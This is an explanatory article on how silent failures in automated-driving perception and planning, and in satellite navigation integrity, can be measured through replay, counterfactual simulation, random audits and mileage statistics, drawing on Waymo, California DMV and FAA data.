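# Measuring silent failures in perception and planning systems: replay, simulation and comparison with ground truth

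## What a silent failure is and why it leaves no record

In automated driving and robotics, a silent failure is an error that sets off no alarm. The system misreads its surroundings or chooses an unsafe action, then keeps operating normally without requesting a human takeover or storing a fault code. Developers and regulators want to know how often this happens, per mile or per encounter with another road user, because an unsupervised vehicle has nobody to catch such errors. The rate is hard to measure because counting failures usually starts with a list of them, and no such list exists for silent failures.

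Most of the evidence comes from automated cars, because companies have driven them many millions of miles, recorded the drives, and sometimes had to explain crashes to investigators. The underlying problem is older than the cars, and aviation engineers defined it precisely in the 1990s.

### From sensors to action

In an automated car, cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. Perception software turns those recordings into a description of the surroundings, typically a list of objects with a type, position and velocity for each. Planning software uses the list to predict where each object will go, then computes a path and a speed for the car. Control software converts the path into steering and braking.

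Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps into the street at dusk from between two parked vans. The camera records her, and a few laser pulses return from her coat. Perception software merges those returns with the nearer van, so the object list contains two vans and no pedestrian. Planning software then plans to continue at 50 km/h, which would be appropriate if the street contained only the two parked vans. Every step after the mistake works as designed. This kind of error, in which a real object never reaches the list, is called a miss. Planning can also fail when the list is complete, for example by predicting that the woman will wait when she walks.

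*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes perception as a network of modules and outputs. For example, a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector each output a list of obstacles, and a fusion module merges the two lists. A detector's output can fail by omitting an object or by giving it the wrong type. The paper uses "failure" broadly, to include wrong answers from a neural network that has no fault in its code or hardware. This can happen, for instance, when an input differs from everything in the network's training data. Ordinary software monitoring tools detect crashes and timeouts but not these wrong answers.

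### Four cases and a formula

Whether the system has erred and whether it has raised an alarm are separate matters, so there are four cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Caught failure: perception omits the woman, a self-check reports a dirty camera, and the car stops | Silent failure: perception omits the woman and the car drives on |
| No failure | False alarm: the car stops because of a "dirty" camera that is in fact clean | Normal driving |

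Coverage is the share of all failures that trigger an alarm. It follows that

silent rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage)

If a system fails ten times per million miles and its alarms catch 90% of failures (a coverage of 0.9), one failure per million miles is silent. Nobody observes the failure rate or coverage directly, because both depend on the total number of failures, including the silent ones. After reviewing the alarms, an operator can observe only the rate of caught failures, which equals the failure rate multiplied by coverage. A fleet that seldom fails and has good alarms can therefore produce the same figure as one that fails often and has poor alarms.

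A system that always sounds the alarm has a coverage of 1, but it also raises false alarms. A useful system must miss few failures and raise few false alarms. It must also sound the alarm in time, because a failure is still effectively silent if the warning arrives after the car has passed a pedestrian.

Researchers who study drivers use the term in nearly the same way. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) placed 48 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car, which steers and brakes while the driver has to keep watching the road. Each driver met six staged failures, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board on a bend. The researchers define a silent failure as one in which the car misses the hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it, and does not ask the driver to take over. They think such failures are probably more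 common in these cars than failures that come with a request. That is a judgement. Their experiment can measure how drivers respond to failures but not how often failures occur, because the researchers scripted every one.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), whose author heads a company in this business, gives a more formal definition. It assumes a check that either authorises or stops each proposed action. The silent-failure indicator F equals 1 when the check authorises the action and at least one of two conditions holds: the action would not pass the check given the true state of the world (M = 0), or the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify acting (V = 0). The second condition makes this definition wider than the one in the table. A car that drives through a blind spot on stale data, and happens to find the road clear, has failed under Or's definition even though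 nothing in its description of the road was wrong. Nobody can fully evaluate F while the system is running, because M depends on the true state, which Or's notation marks as partly unobserved.

### The aviation version: hazardously misleading information

Pilots who descend through cloud on satellite guidance face the same problem, with a computed position instead of an object list. If the receiver's position is wrong by 60 metres and the instrument shows no fault, the pilot cannot tell. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) operates, therefore broadcasts GPS corrections and the data a receiver needs to compute a protection level, an upper bound on its own position error. Each type of approach has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver raises an alarm and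 the pilot may not use the guidance.

The dangerous case is a large error when the protection level is small. Walter, Enge and Hansen, in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*, called a navigation solution "hazardously misleading information" if its error exceeds the limit and the system has not alerted the pilot. They write that the probability of this must be below 1 in 10 million per precision approach.

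Engineers at Stanford created what is now called the Stanford diagram to test a system against such a requirement. A primary source is the Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, a web page that Andrew Hansen wrote in the late 1990s. The horizontal axis shows the true position error, and the vertical axis shows the protection level, which is the maximum error the receiver reported at that moment. The system adds a point every second, and the colour of each small cell shows how many points it contains. Error and protection level are equal on the diagonal, so the error was within the reported maximum at points above it and exceeded that maximum at points below it.

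Lines at the alert limit divide the plot further, and the result lines up closely with the four cases, if "failure" means an error beyond the alert limit:

- protection level above the limit, error above it: a caught failure
- protection level above the limit, error below it: a false alarm
- protection level below the limit, error above it: a silent failure
- both below the limit: normal operation, provided the bound contains the error

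Usage varies over the remaining sliver, where the error breaks the protection level but stays within the alert limit. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, call this merely "misleading" and keep "hazardously" for errors beyond the alert limit. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) counts an event whenever the error exceeds the protection level and the system fails to correct it within 6.2 seconds. By that count there were no events in the last quarter of 2025, and there have been none since the public service began in August 2000. At the tightest of the 2025 maxima, in Puerto Vallarta, the protection level was still almost three times the error. (A car at 50 km/h covers about 86 metres in 6.2 seconds, so the aviation allowance would be of little use on a street.)

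All of this depends on knowing the true error. The Stanford engineers knew it because their antenna stood still at a surveyed location, so they could subtract the reported position from the real one every second. An aircraft in flight can't make that comparison. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) notes that the user has real-time access only to the protection level and never to the true error. The diagram records silent failures only at places where someone had arranged in advance to know the true position.

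Road vehicles have inherited the method for determining their position, the part of their task most like an aircraft's. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the diagram and its vocabulary to self-driving cars. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) tests a camera-based system on 15,000 samples and finds that the protection level contained the error in about 99% of them. That met the paper's target but is far below the 99.99999% that the Stanford page gives for aircraft, a figure that 15,000 samples would be too few to confirm. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, notes that integrity monitoring for sensors in general has been researched intensively only in recent years.

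The idea is even harder to apply to perception. A position error is a distance in metres, and a receiver can put a bound on it. The woman between the vans has no entry in the object list, so the system has nothing to put a bound on, and nobody has surveyed her position.

### Why the record is missing

Silent failures leave no record mainly because a car has no ground truth at run time. To discover that its object list is incomplete, the car would need a more complete list, and if it had one it would use that for driving. Antonante and colleagues say that in practice engineers can rarely measure whether a perception module is failing. Engineers can check whether the module's outputs are plausible and agree with one another, but this is a weaker test because two outputs can agree and both be wrong.

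A detection network can be wrong without reporting low confidence. It attaches a score to each object it reports, and a low score could serve as a warning, but a wrong answer can get a high score and a missed object often gets no score at all. Software usually discards candidate objects that score below a threshold, so the planner receives the same empty patch of road whether the detector found nothing or the software discarded what it found.

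The alarm may also depend on the same evidence as the error. A simple takeover request might fire when the planned path conflicts with an object on the list. If perception has left the woman off the list, the software computes no conflict and sends no request, so the same omission causes both the danger and the missing alarm. A similar problem occurs in satellite navigation. Certain distortions of a satellite's signal shift the measurements of every receiver of the same design by the same amount, so, as Walter and colleagues point out, a network of identical receivers cannot detect the shift by comparing measurements, however many receivers it has.

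*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a paper on AI systems in general, distinguishes two kinds of blind spot. A blind spot is "incidental" if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has installed the check, and "structural" if no function of those signals could distinguish the failure from normal operation. If a car's lidar registers a pedestrian but its camera software misses her, the blind spot is incidental, and comparing the two could remove it. If neither sensor receives anything usable from her, the blind spot is structural and the car needs a different sensor. Engineers have built separate runtime monitors to remove incidental blind spots.

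Most errors also do no harm, even though the weakness behind them remains. A detector that cannot pick out dark coats at dusk makes no visible difference on most evenings, because nobody steps out from between the vans or the car is in the other lane. Walter and colleagues work through an example with real satellite geometry. A receiver uses eight satellites, and the measurement from one of them is off by 25 metres. With all eight in use, that satellite has a weight of 0.162 in the vertical position, so the error is about 4 metres, which nobody would notice under a protection level of 33.3 metres. For a user who loses a second satellite, low on the horizon, the weight of the faulty one rises to 2.005, and the same fault causes a vertical error of just over 50 metres. The protection level rises only to 48.6 metres, which is still within the 50-metre limit for that approach, so no alarm sounds.

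Tossaint and colleagues changed the Stanford diagram to address this. For each second of data, they compute the error and the protection level for every combination of four or more satellites that a receiver could have been using. One day of data produced more than 17 million combinations. On one day in the Canary Islands, a test system that was never meant for safety-critical use looked safe when judged by outcomes alone, because its ordinary Stanford diagram had no misleading points. The version with all combinations had a huge number of them.

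The last reason is that cameras and lidar generate more data than anyone can watch, and often more than a fleet can afford to keep. Operators therefore tend to save or review only the minutes around a trigger, such as a fault code, hard braking, a takeover by the driver or a collision. A missed detection on an empty road sets off none of these triggers, so the recording may stay on the car's disk for a while before newer data overwrites it.

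### What a log can and cannot supply

Even a complete log does not show where the system made an error. For the evening in question, it holds the raw camera images and an object list with two vans on it. That list looks the same as one from an evening when the two vans really were the only objects on the street. To find the error, someone has to compare the list with a reference, which also contains errors. The reference can be labels that a person adds after looking at the images, or the output of software that processes the recording afterwards.

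Engineers can still use the logs to rerun the drive, in either of two ways. In open-loop replay, they feed the recorded sensor data to the software, whose outputs don't change the recorded drive. This suits perception, because engineers can run a new detector on the old images and see whether the woman now appears on the list. Rerunning the old detector would normally reproduce the miss.

Open-loop replay soon becomes unreliable for testing planning, because the recording does not respond to the new software's commands. If the software commands the brakes three seconds before the vans, the recording still shows the view from a car that did not brake. Closed-loop simulation removes this mismatch. The software's commands move a simulated car, and the simulator generates what the sensors would record from the new position, so braking early changes the scene half a second later. The drawback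 is that the simulator must also generate the images and the behaviour of everyone else on the street, including whether the woman hurries or steps back.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

Alarms and triggers determine which data people review, so the straightforward remedy is to review a random sample of the rest as well. The following invented numbers illustrate how much this helps.

A fleet records 1,000,000 encounters with pedestrians. A monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 400 were real failures and 600 were false alarms. The failure rate is therefore at least 400 per million, but it could be higher because the monitor may have missed some failures. If the monitor catches 99% of failures, it missed about 4. If it catches 50%, it missed 400, and if it catches 10%, it missed 3,600. The flagged events fit all three cases equally well. Changes in the count over time are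 also ambiguous. If the confirmed count falls to 200 with next year's software, the car may be failing half as often, or the monitor may be catching half as large a share of the failures.

Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 encounters drawn at random from the 999,000 that the monitor did not flag, and find no failures. There could still be failures among the other 996,000.

Let p be the share of unflagged encounters that contain a failure. One random encounter is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean an audit would have only a 5% chance of happening:

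(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

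With n = 3,000 the bound is 1 in 1,000. Applied to 999,000 unflagged encounters, it allows up to about 999 silent failures, more than twice the 400 failures that the monitor caught. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from about 29% (400/1,399) to 100%. The bound is only an upper limit, and the true number of silent failures may well be zero. But if there were 400, as many as the monitor caught, an audit of 3,000 encounters would still miss all of them about 30% of the time. To show with the same confidence that no more than 40 remain, the reviewers would have to examine roughly 75,000 encounters and find no failures.

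The calculation also depends on three assumptions that are easy to violate. The sample has to be random, so reviewers can't pick encounters because they look interesting or are still on the disk. The encounters have to be roughly independent, and 3,000 clips from one sunny afternoon on one street are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent encounters. The reviewers also have to recognise every failure they look at. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises from 999 to about 1,250.

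Splitting the audit by road type or weather can make the total bound too pessimistic, because combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. If the same fleet is divided into ten equal groups of 99,900 unflagged encounters, and an audit of 300 in each again finds no failures, every group has a bound of 1%, or 999 failures. The ten bounds add up to 9,990 because the sum assumes that all ten groups are at their upper limits at once. Yet the pooled figure can mislead in the other direction, by averaging a bad record at dusk with a good one at noon. In aviation, the limit of 1 in 10 million applies, in principle, to each approach under its own conditions, and Walter and colleagues say explicitly that it is not an average over all approaches.

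### Why collected incidents do not give the rate

Public collections of failures seem to offer a way to avoid sampling. In August 2026 Bajaj published one with 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, plus 14 composite cases excluded from the counts. Nineteen of the 36 incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and the failure came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The proportion varied widely by type, from all five failures of evaluation systems to none of the four infrastructure failures. The infrastructure result makes sense, since an overloaded server returns error messages.

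Most of the systems in the collection are language models. One exception is a system from the robotaxi company Waymo, which made a lighting-related error. Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents into the same types as Bajaj had, but did not check the "silent" label.

Even with perfect labels, a larger problem would remain. The collection contains only incidents that somebody discovered, and one kind of failure may be more likely to be discovered than the other. Suppose that failures with an alarm are ten times as likely to become public, because an alarm leaves a record. The 19 silent failures and 17 failures with an alarm in the collection would then imply a true silent share of about 92%. The bias could equally run the other way, since operators often fix a failure that raises an alarm before it hurts anyone, and such a failure never reaches a court.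 With a factor of ten in that direction, the true share would be about 10%. We can't tell from the collection which figure is closer. Even a correct share of incidents would not be a rate, because nobody has counted the uses of these systems in which a failure could have occurred.

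## 2014 to 2020: test drivers as detectors, and replay of what they prevented

A company knows how many miles its test fleet has driven, so it has the denominator for a failure rate, which a collection of incidents lacks. The test driver also serves as a second observer, watching the street and taking over if the car seems about to do something dangerous. Because drivers use their own eyes and not the car's object list, they may see the woman between the vans when the perception software has missed her. The takeover then marks a moment in the log when no alarm sounded.

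A disengagement is the end of automated driving, whether the driver or the software causes it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing on its roads to report two kinds every year: those in which the technology detected its own failure, and those in which the driver had to take control for safety. The reports therefore separated failures with an alarm from failures without one, although the DMV had not set out to study silent failures.

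### Google's thirteen simulated contacts

Google, whose car project became the company Waymo a year later, filed its first report in December 2015. It covered 424,331 miles over 14 months. In 272 cases the software raised an alarm and handed control to the driver. In another 69, which Google judged relevant to safety, only the driver noticed anything wrong. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not intervened. That is a rate of one "simulated contact", as Google called them, per 32,600 miles.

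The blog post *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes Chris Urmson, who then headed the project's engineering, on what the 13 were. Two involved traffic cones, and another driver's reckless behaviour caused three. Whether those three count as silent failures is debatable, since a car whose software does everything right can still be hit by somebody running a red light. But the test drivers did avoid these collisions, so someone who acted early enough could avoid them. Without the three, the rate is one per 42,400 miles. The cones should stay in the count. Hitting one does little harm, but a car that would do so has either missed an object or misjudged its own path.

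Urmson was encouraged that eight of the contacts came from about 53,000 miles in 2014 and only five from the rest of the period. The rate was one per 6,600 miles in 2014 and one per 74,000 afterward, so the overall figure describes neither part well. Because the later rate is based on only five events, its 95% interval is wide, from about one per 32,000 miles to one per 229,000.

### A better rate with a worse share of alarms

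The next year's report, Waymo (2016), no longer gave a number of simulated contacts, but it did repeat the division between alarms and drivers.

| | 2015 report | 2016 report |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 424,331 | 635,868 |
| Reported disengagements | 341 | 124 |
| With an alarm, per 1,000 miles | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Noticed only by the driver, per 1,000 miles | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Share with an alarm | 80% | about 35% |

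The overall rate fell by 75%, and nearly all of the fall came from disengagements with an alarm. The rate of disengagements that only the driver noticed fell by 19%, which could be chance with so few events. If we treat the reported disengagements as the failures, the last row is a rough estimate of coverage, which more than halved in the same year. The estimate is rough because some alarms were surely false and some takeovers unnecessary. The overall rate alone doesn't show that silent failures fell much less than the rest.

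According to Waymo, the main triggers for the alarms were lost communication between the primary and backup computers (a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the accelerometers or GPS, and anomalies in steering and braking. None of these triggers checks whether the object list is complete. The report attributes 20 disengagements to a "perception discrepancy", and its appendix classes every perception discrepancy as a takeover by the driver rather than a failure that the software detected. The appendix also gives the time drivers took to respond to an alarm, 0.90 seconds on average, but leaves this blank for the perception discrepancies because there was no alarm to respond to.

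Drivers were also the only ones to notice the 30 "unwanted maneuvers" and the 6 wrong predictions of what someone else would do. These look more like planning failures.

### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

A takeover shows that a driver was worried. To find out whether the worry was justified, engineers have to work out what the car would have done next, which the takeover itself prevented from happening. They use counterfactual simulation, and Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, set out Waymo's version:

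1. Take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over.
2. Start the driving software from that state, feed it the recorded sensor data, and let its commands move a simulated car for a few seconds.
3. Compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If they never overlap, count no contact and stop.
4. If they do overlap, replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how someone would react to the simulated car, and check again.
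5. If the two still touch, count a contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

Waymo ran the software version that was on the car at the time. Testing a newer version would have overstated its performance, because engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it.

The fourth step is there because recorded traffic can't react to the simulated car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and speeds up. In simulation the software keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, drives through the simulated car. A real driver would probably have braked. Waymo's models therefore give the other road user a response time and a limited ability to brake or swerve, calibrated on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

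Some invented numbers show how the same software mistake can end in a collision or a miss, depending on how the replay models the pedestrian. Suppose a test driver takes over just as the woman steps out from between the vans, 25 metres ahead. In the replay, the software still has no pedestrian on its list and continues at 50 km/h, so the car reaches her line 1.8 seconds later. She walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the car's path covers the strip between 1.0 and 2.8 metres from where she started. After 1.8 seconds she has walked 2.5 metres, and the car hits her. If she had set out 0.3 seconds earlier, the car would have just missed her. If she sees the car and stops after 0.7 seconds, she is two centimetres short of its path, but if she takes a full second to stop, she is standing in it.

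Waymo wrote in 2016 that its simulator could create thousands of variations on an event by changing the timing, speed and angle at which the car and other road users moved. Engineers could then report the share of variations that end in contact. For the 2020 paper, however, Waymo used models that produce a single response to a given situation, for simplicity and transparency. Each takeover therefore counts as a contact or not, regardless of how close the outcome was. Schwall and colleagues mention probabilities as a possible improvement.

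The order of the steps also introduces a bias. The model of human reactions is applied only after the recorded paths have overlapped, so it can remove a contact but never add one. If the test driver brakes and a cyclist swings wide in response, the recorded cyclist is also a safe distance from the simulated car, and the procedure clears the event at step three. But the cyclist might not have swung wide if the car had kept going. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions would not have happened, and that some events without simulated contact might have ended in a collision, for instance if the other person had been distracted.

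### Waymo's 47 contacts

The paper applies this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a test driver on board. It adds 65,000 miles driven without a test driver in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Waymo counted every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. The paper lists 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

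The test drivers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57%, and made two others less severe. In those two, the driver took over but the vehicles still collided. Waymo listed them by their simulated outcome because the replay was somewhat worse than the real collision, so counting every contact listed that way as prevented would wrongly give 29, or 62%.

Waymo rated the severity of each contact using the classes of ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. The classes run from S0, where nobody is expected to be hurt, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. Waymo assigned each contact to a class based on what the car hit or was hit by, the speed and angle of impact, and the change in each vehicle's velocity, using methods it had developed from national crash databases. It split S1 by whether an airbag in any of the vehicles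 deployed or would have deployed.

| | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts reached S1, compared with four of the 18 actual ones. In fourteen of the actual contacts, another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, often at very low speed, and a test driver can do little to prevent that. Crash records alone would therefore have understated both the number of contacts and their severity. The simulated severities, however, depend on the simulator's assumptions. They cover only the first impact, and in the worst case, a car turning left across the Waymo car's path, the estimate was close to the boundary with S2.

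The paper doesn't establish how many of the 27 prevented contacts were silent failures, because it sorts them by the geometry of the collision and by what other people did wrong. In all eight contacts at airbag level, another driver had broken a rule or failed to yield. One was travelling the wrong way at night. In the replay, the Waymo software detected that car and braked to a stop in its lane, and the other car struck it at 29 mph (Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve). It is hard to call that a failure of perception or planning. Four other simulated contacts look more like such failures. Each time, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn while another car tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over, but in the replay the software made the turn.

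Twenty-seven prevented contacts in 6.1 million miles is one per 226,000 miles, about a seventh of Google's rate in the 2015 report. The software had no doubt improved, but the ratio does not measure by how much, because Google had driven on different roads, mostly around Mountain View, California, and had used an earlier simulator.

### Thousands of takeovers, sorted by the company

The counts of 13 and 27 contacts depended on first deciding which takeovers mattered. Waymo's cars switched in and out of automated driving many times a day, and the company said disengagements numbered many thousands a year, but it reported 124 for 2016. Most of the others were routine. Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and they also did so to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic. The company used its simulator to help decide which takeovers had safety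 significance, so if a simulation wrongly makes an event look insignificant, people outside the company are unlikely to hear of it.

The 2020 result is sensitive to such errors. Schwall and colleagues write that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 27 did, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulator wrongly showed no contact in one of every thousand, it missed at least 27 more contacts, and the true number is at least double the published one.

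Waymo did check parts of the simulator against reality. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a companion paper by Webb, Smith and colleagues, describes closed-course tests to confirm, for example, that a simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. Such a test provides little evidence about how other road users behave, such as a startled cyclist.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable still, because each company decided for itself when safety had "required" a takeover. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* added up the reports of the nine companies that tested in California in 2016. Waymo had driven over 95% of the miles and reported 124 of the 2,578 disengagements. Waymo therefore averaged one disengagement per 5,100 miles, while the other eight together averaged one every 14 miles or less. Some of this gap of more than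 300 to 1 was surely real, because Waymo had been working on self-driving cars for longer. We can't tell from the figures how much of it came from what each company chose to report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason.

People still used disengagements as a score. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro had gone from 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 to 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, and said this did little to inspire confidence in its planned service. Nuro's cars may have become worse, but disengagements also rise when a company moves to harder streets or tells its drivers to be more careful.

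### What the driver cannot see

Test drivers catch only some of a system's failures, and nobody has measured what fraction. A driver sees the street and what the car does, but seldom has reason to check the list of objects the system has detected. If the system misses a woman in a dark coat who stays on the pavement, the driver sees no effect. Takeovers therefore reveal only failures that are about to matter and that look wrong from the driver's seat. They also miss dangers that the driver overlooks, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, who is hard for both people and cameras to see.

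Waymo worked to keep its drivers alert by choosing people with good driving records, training them, restricting their phone use and monitoring them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect such drivers to avoid collisions better than someone driving an ordinary car, since their only task is to watch. That may well be right, but it concerns how drivers respond to a visible conflict, not what share of the software's errors they notice.

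Cautious test drivers also make replay harder. They take over early, perhaps two seconds before the software would have had to brake, when the software may have been about to brake anyway. The earlier the takeover, the longer the stretch that the simulator has to invent, and the further the simulated car drifts from where the real sensors recorded the scene. A late takeover leaves less to guess, but no company can ask its drivers to delay, so safer testing produces less direct evidence about the software.

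### California drops the count, and the driver leaves

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that end disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because so many takeovers were precautionary or routine. The industry had made this argument in its comments. With a driver on board, companies must now report only takeovers made in response to a "system failure", which the DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving task on a sustained basis.

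This should remove much of the noise, but it may also remove the takeovers of most interest here. If perception software misses a pedestrian while every component is running as designed, a company could argue that the software made an error but did not malfunction. However, the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the DMV could read those words as covering the missed pedestrian.

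The same rules require companies to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, and to state what kind of object made the car brake. "No recognized object" is one of the possible answers. These reports should reveal cases where a car braked for nothing and some where it detected an obstacle late, but not cases where it never detected the obstacle, because it wouldn't have braked.

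These methods all depend on a person in the driver's seat. In Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles there was one contact, when another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and there were no takeovers to replay. By 2025 driverless testing was no longer rare. Figures from the California State Assembly show that 4.192 million of the state's roughly 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 had no driver on board. For those miles the new rules cover collisions, hard braking and cars that get stuck, so they don't require a report when a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes half a metre from her without braking.

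## 2016 to 2019: the limits of counting miles, and two fatal crashes

A driverless car produces no takeovers, but it can still crash. Crashes are easier to count than takeovers because outsiders can often check them and nobody has to simulate what might have happened. However, serious crashes are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record could show whether it was safe. They published the result in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

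### The arithmetic of 275 million miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which the rule of three gives as 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in six weeks, as Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, but those cars would be on public roads before they had been shown to be safe.

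This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million. A safe fleet can also fail through bad luck. A fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

A clean 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To prove that it is better, the test has to detect the difference between the human rate λ₀ and the fleet's lower rate λ₁:

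n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Measure a death rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
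| Prove a death rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion |
| Prove a death rate 5% below the human one | 215 billion |

About 99 people would die during the 11-billion-mile test, compared with 124 at the human rate. Even these distances are optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

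Comparing a fleet with human drivers on less serious outcomes takes much less driving. Police and other records give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on that measure. Large improvements are also easier to prove. A fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allows two deaths.

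### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the fleet's death rate stays the same throughout the test, but developers change the software every few weeks or months. Suppose a company has driven 275 million miles without a death, spread equally over ten versions. The current version has driven only 27.5 million of them. Those miles alone can only show that its death rate is no higher than 10.9 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

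Miles driven with earlier versions still provide some evidence about the new one, since most of the code and most of the car are usually the same. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the versions are, which engineers can't determine from the mileage. An update that makes a detector better at recognising dark coats might also make it worse at recognising wheelchairs. Engineers can rerun old logs to look for such regressions, but only in situations that the logs contain.

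Waymo pools data from all versions of its software when it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The company says that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that pooling is common in vehicle safety research. Pooling suits estimates of how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but it is less suited to judging a newly installed version. The company says it uses a separate approval process for that.

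### Waymo at 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance used in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
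|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |

This is strong evidence that the service causes less harm than human drivers would over the same distance. Three is a small count, but the upper end of its 95% interval is only about nine, far below 58. Some doubt remains about the benchmark, because Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. It also could not adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

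Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. By the arithmetic above, even a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would need roughly twice the distance Waymo has driven.

The table is much less informative about silent failures. It includes crashes in which the software made no mistake, such as those another driver caused, and excludes every mistake that ended without contact. If we assume for simplicity that perception missed the pedestrian in all seven crashes that injured one, the same crash record is consistent with very different numbers of misses. If one such miss in 1,000 ends in an injury, the cars missed about 7,000 pedestrians, or one every 39,000 miles; if one in 100,000 does, they missed about 700,000, or one every 390 miles.

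Passengers may reasonably care only about crashes, but a crash rate measured in Phoenix depends on both the detector and the streets, so it may not hold when the service changes. A detector that often misses pedestrians far from the car's path may do little harm in Phoenix but much more in a city where people cross wherever they like.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Developers also drive test miles to find faults and fix them. Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used two imaginary cars to show why this might not work. Both have driven a billion miles and met an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles.

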